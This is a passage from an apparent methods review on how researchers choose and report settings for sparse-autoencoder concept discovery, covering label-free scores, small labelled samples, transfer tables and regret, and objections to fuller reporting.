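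Different scores ranked Chanin's very different SAEs in moderately similar orders, but the average correlation between their rankings of the four similar Matryoshka variants was only 0.08. A score that can separate good designs from bad ones may therefore be useless for choosing between similar settings, so researchers should report how well it agrees with labels for the kind of choice they recommend it for.

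Ryu and colleagues tested a label-free rule for setting two thresholds in DESCAPE. The rule sets the penalty threshold at the 90th percentile of the estimates on unlabelled prompts. For Llama-3.1, this gave a penalty threshold of 7.4, far above the range of 2.5 to 3.5 they had searched, but the TruthfulQA score was only half a point lower than with the global setting. This suggests that the exact penalty threshold matters little here, though the rule also changed the second threshold.

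However, their two sets of results are inconsistent. In the comparison with labels, the best setting on TruthfulQA is 0.5, 0.0 and 1.5 points above the global one for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, respectively. The label-free results imply gaps of 0.0, 1.5 and 0.0 points. The two analyses may have used different samples or different definitions of the best setting. If all the scores were published, readers could find out why the results differ.

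### How much a small annotated sample can add

Labels on the target data are the most direct evidence of whether settings transfer, but researchers disagree about how much a small sample can show. In semi-supervised learning, where methods combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, researchers have often tuned on more labels than they trained on. Oliver and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, repeated their comparison of methods with smaller validation sets. They could tell some methods apart when the validation set was as large as the labelled training set, but not when it was a tenth of that size. They warn that methods that need heavy tuning on large validation sets may be of limited use in practice.

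*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) reports more encouraging results on four medical data sets. Tuning with a limited number of labels steadily raised validation accuracy, and the improvement carried over to the test data. The two findings are compatible, because a sample too small to rank two good methods can still rule out bad settings.

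Researchers can also get more information from each label. *DMT* (2020) uses only 200 labelled images to choose settings for an image classifier, so one image changes the accuracy by half a percentage point and small differences between settings are hard to see. It therefore scores each correct answer by the probability the classifier gave it, instead of counting it as 1. This score can separate two settings that are right about the same images, but it also rises when a classifier becomes more confident without being right more often. Sparse probing could use the same kind of score, as long as papers also report ordinary accuracy.

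Papers should report whether the labelled sample influenced the setting, because if it did, the score on that sample is biased upwards. Publishing the labelled examples would let others check the score and give the next user of similar data a better benchmark.

### Objections to fuller reporting

An obvious objection is that this kind of reporting can require many experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* needed 61 experiments to evaluate its method with domains left out on five data sets, and it notes that recent papers rarely report such results because they require so many experiments.

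Concept discovery avoids much of this computation. In domain generalisation, one model learns from several domains at once, so leaving out a different domain means training a new model. In the worked example, each data set has its own runs. The 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 runs that fill the diagonal also fill every other cell, so researchers who have tuned on each data set only have to publish the results they already have. At SynthSAEBench's 15 to 20 minutes per SAE, 60 runs would take 15 to 20 hours.

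The objection is more serious for researchers who train large SAEs or who have tuned on only one data set. They could train models with the frozen setting and with two or three alternatives on each additional data set. If an alternative does much better than the frozen setting, the regret is at least the difference between them, apart from noise. If none does, an untried setting may still be better.

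Another objection is that even a full transfer table covers only annotated data and omits the user's own data, which is the case that matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that, in their own field, testing on left-out domains estimates performance on a new domain only if all the domains come from a common population. Annotated data sets are not a random sample of the data people want to study, because someone chose them for concepts that were practical to label.

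The table is still useful if its data sets differ in known ways. If regret stays low when the images change but rises when the concepts become rarer, a user whose data contains rare concepts has a specific reason for caution. The user can then test the setting on a small annotated sample of the target data, though not for concepts that nobody has labelled.

Finally, researchers may fill in a checklist without changing what they do. A statement that they tuned all methods fairly is easy to write but hard to check. It would be better to ask for data files, such as a table with one row for every combination of setting, data set and seed, including failed runs. Readers could recalculate the regret from such a file and would notice missing combinations. This would make selective reporting harder, although researchers could still leave out an entire early search.

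### Which practices have been tested

There is good experimental evidence that the missing information can change conclusions. Dodge and colleagues showed this for tuning budgets, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed it for the data used to choose settings. In a follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the best score for a given budget. The two biased estimators led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, probably because their estimates varied less.

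The evidence on concept discovery covers only some of the items. The studies of disentangling autoencoders tested transferred settings and small labelled samples, but they reported win rates and agreement between rankings instead of regret.

Publishing the full transfer table and every score, and routinely reporting how well label-free scores agree with labelled ones, are still proposals. Chang and colleagues illustrate their workflow with one case study in astronomy and do not compare it with other ways of working. *Show Your Work* proposes a checklist but does not test whether papers that follow it have more reliable results. One could test full reporting by giving independent teams the same unlabelled data, giving some teams a standard paper and others a paper with full reporting, and then using hidden labels to compare the regret of the settings they choose.
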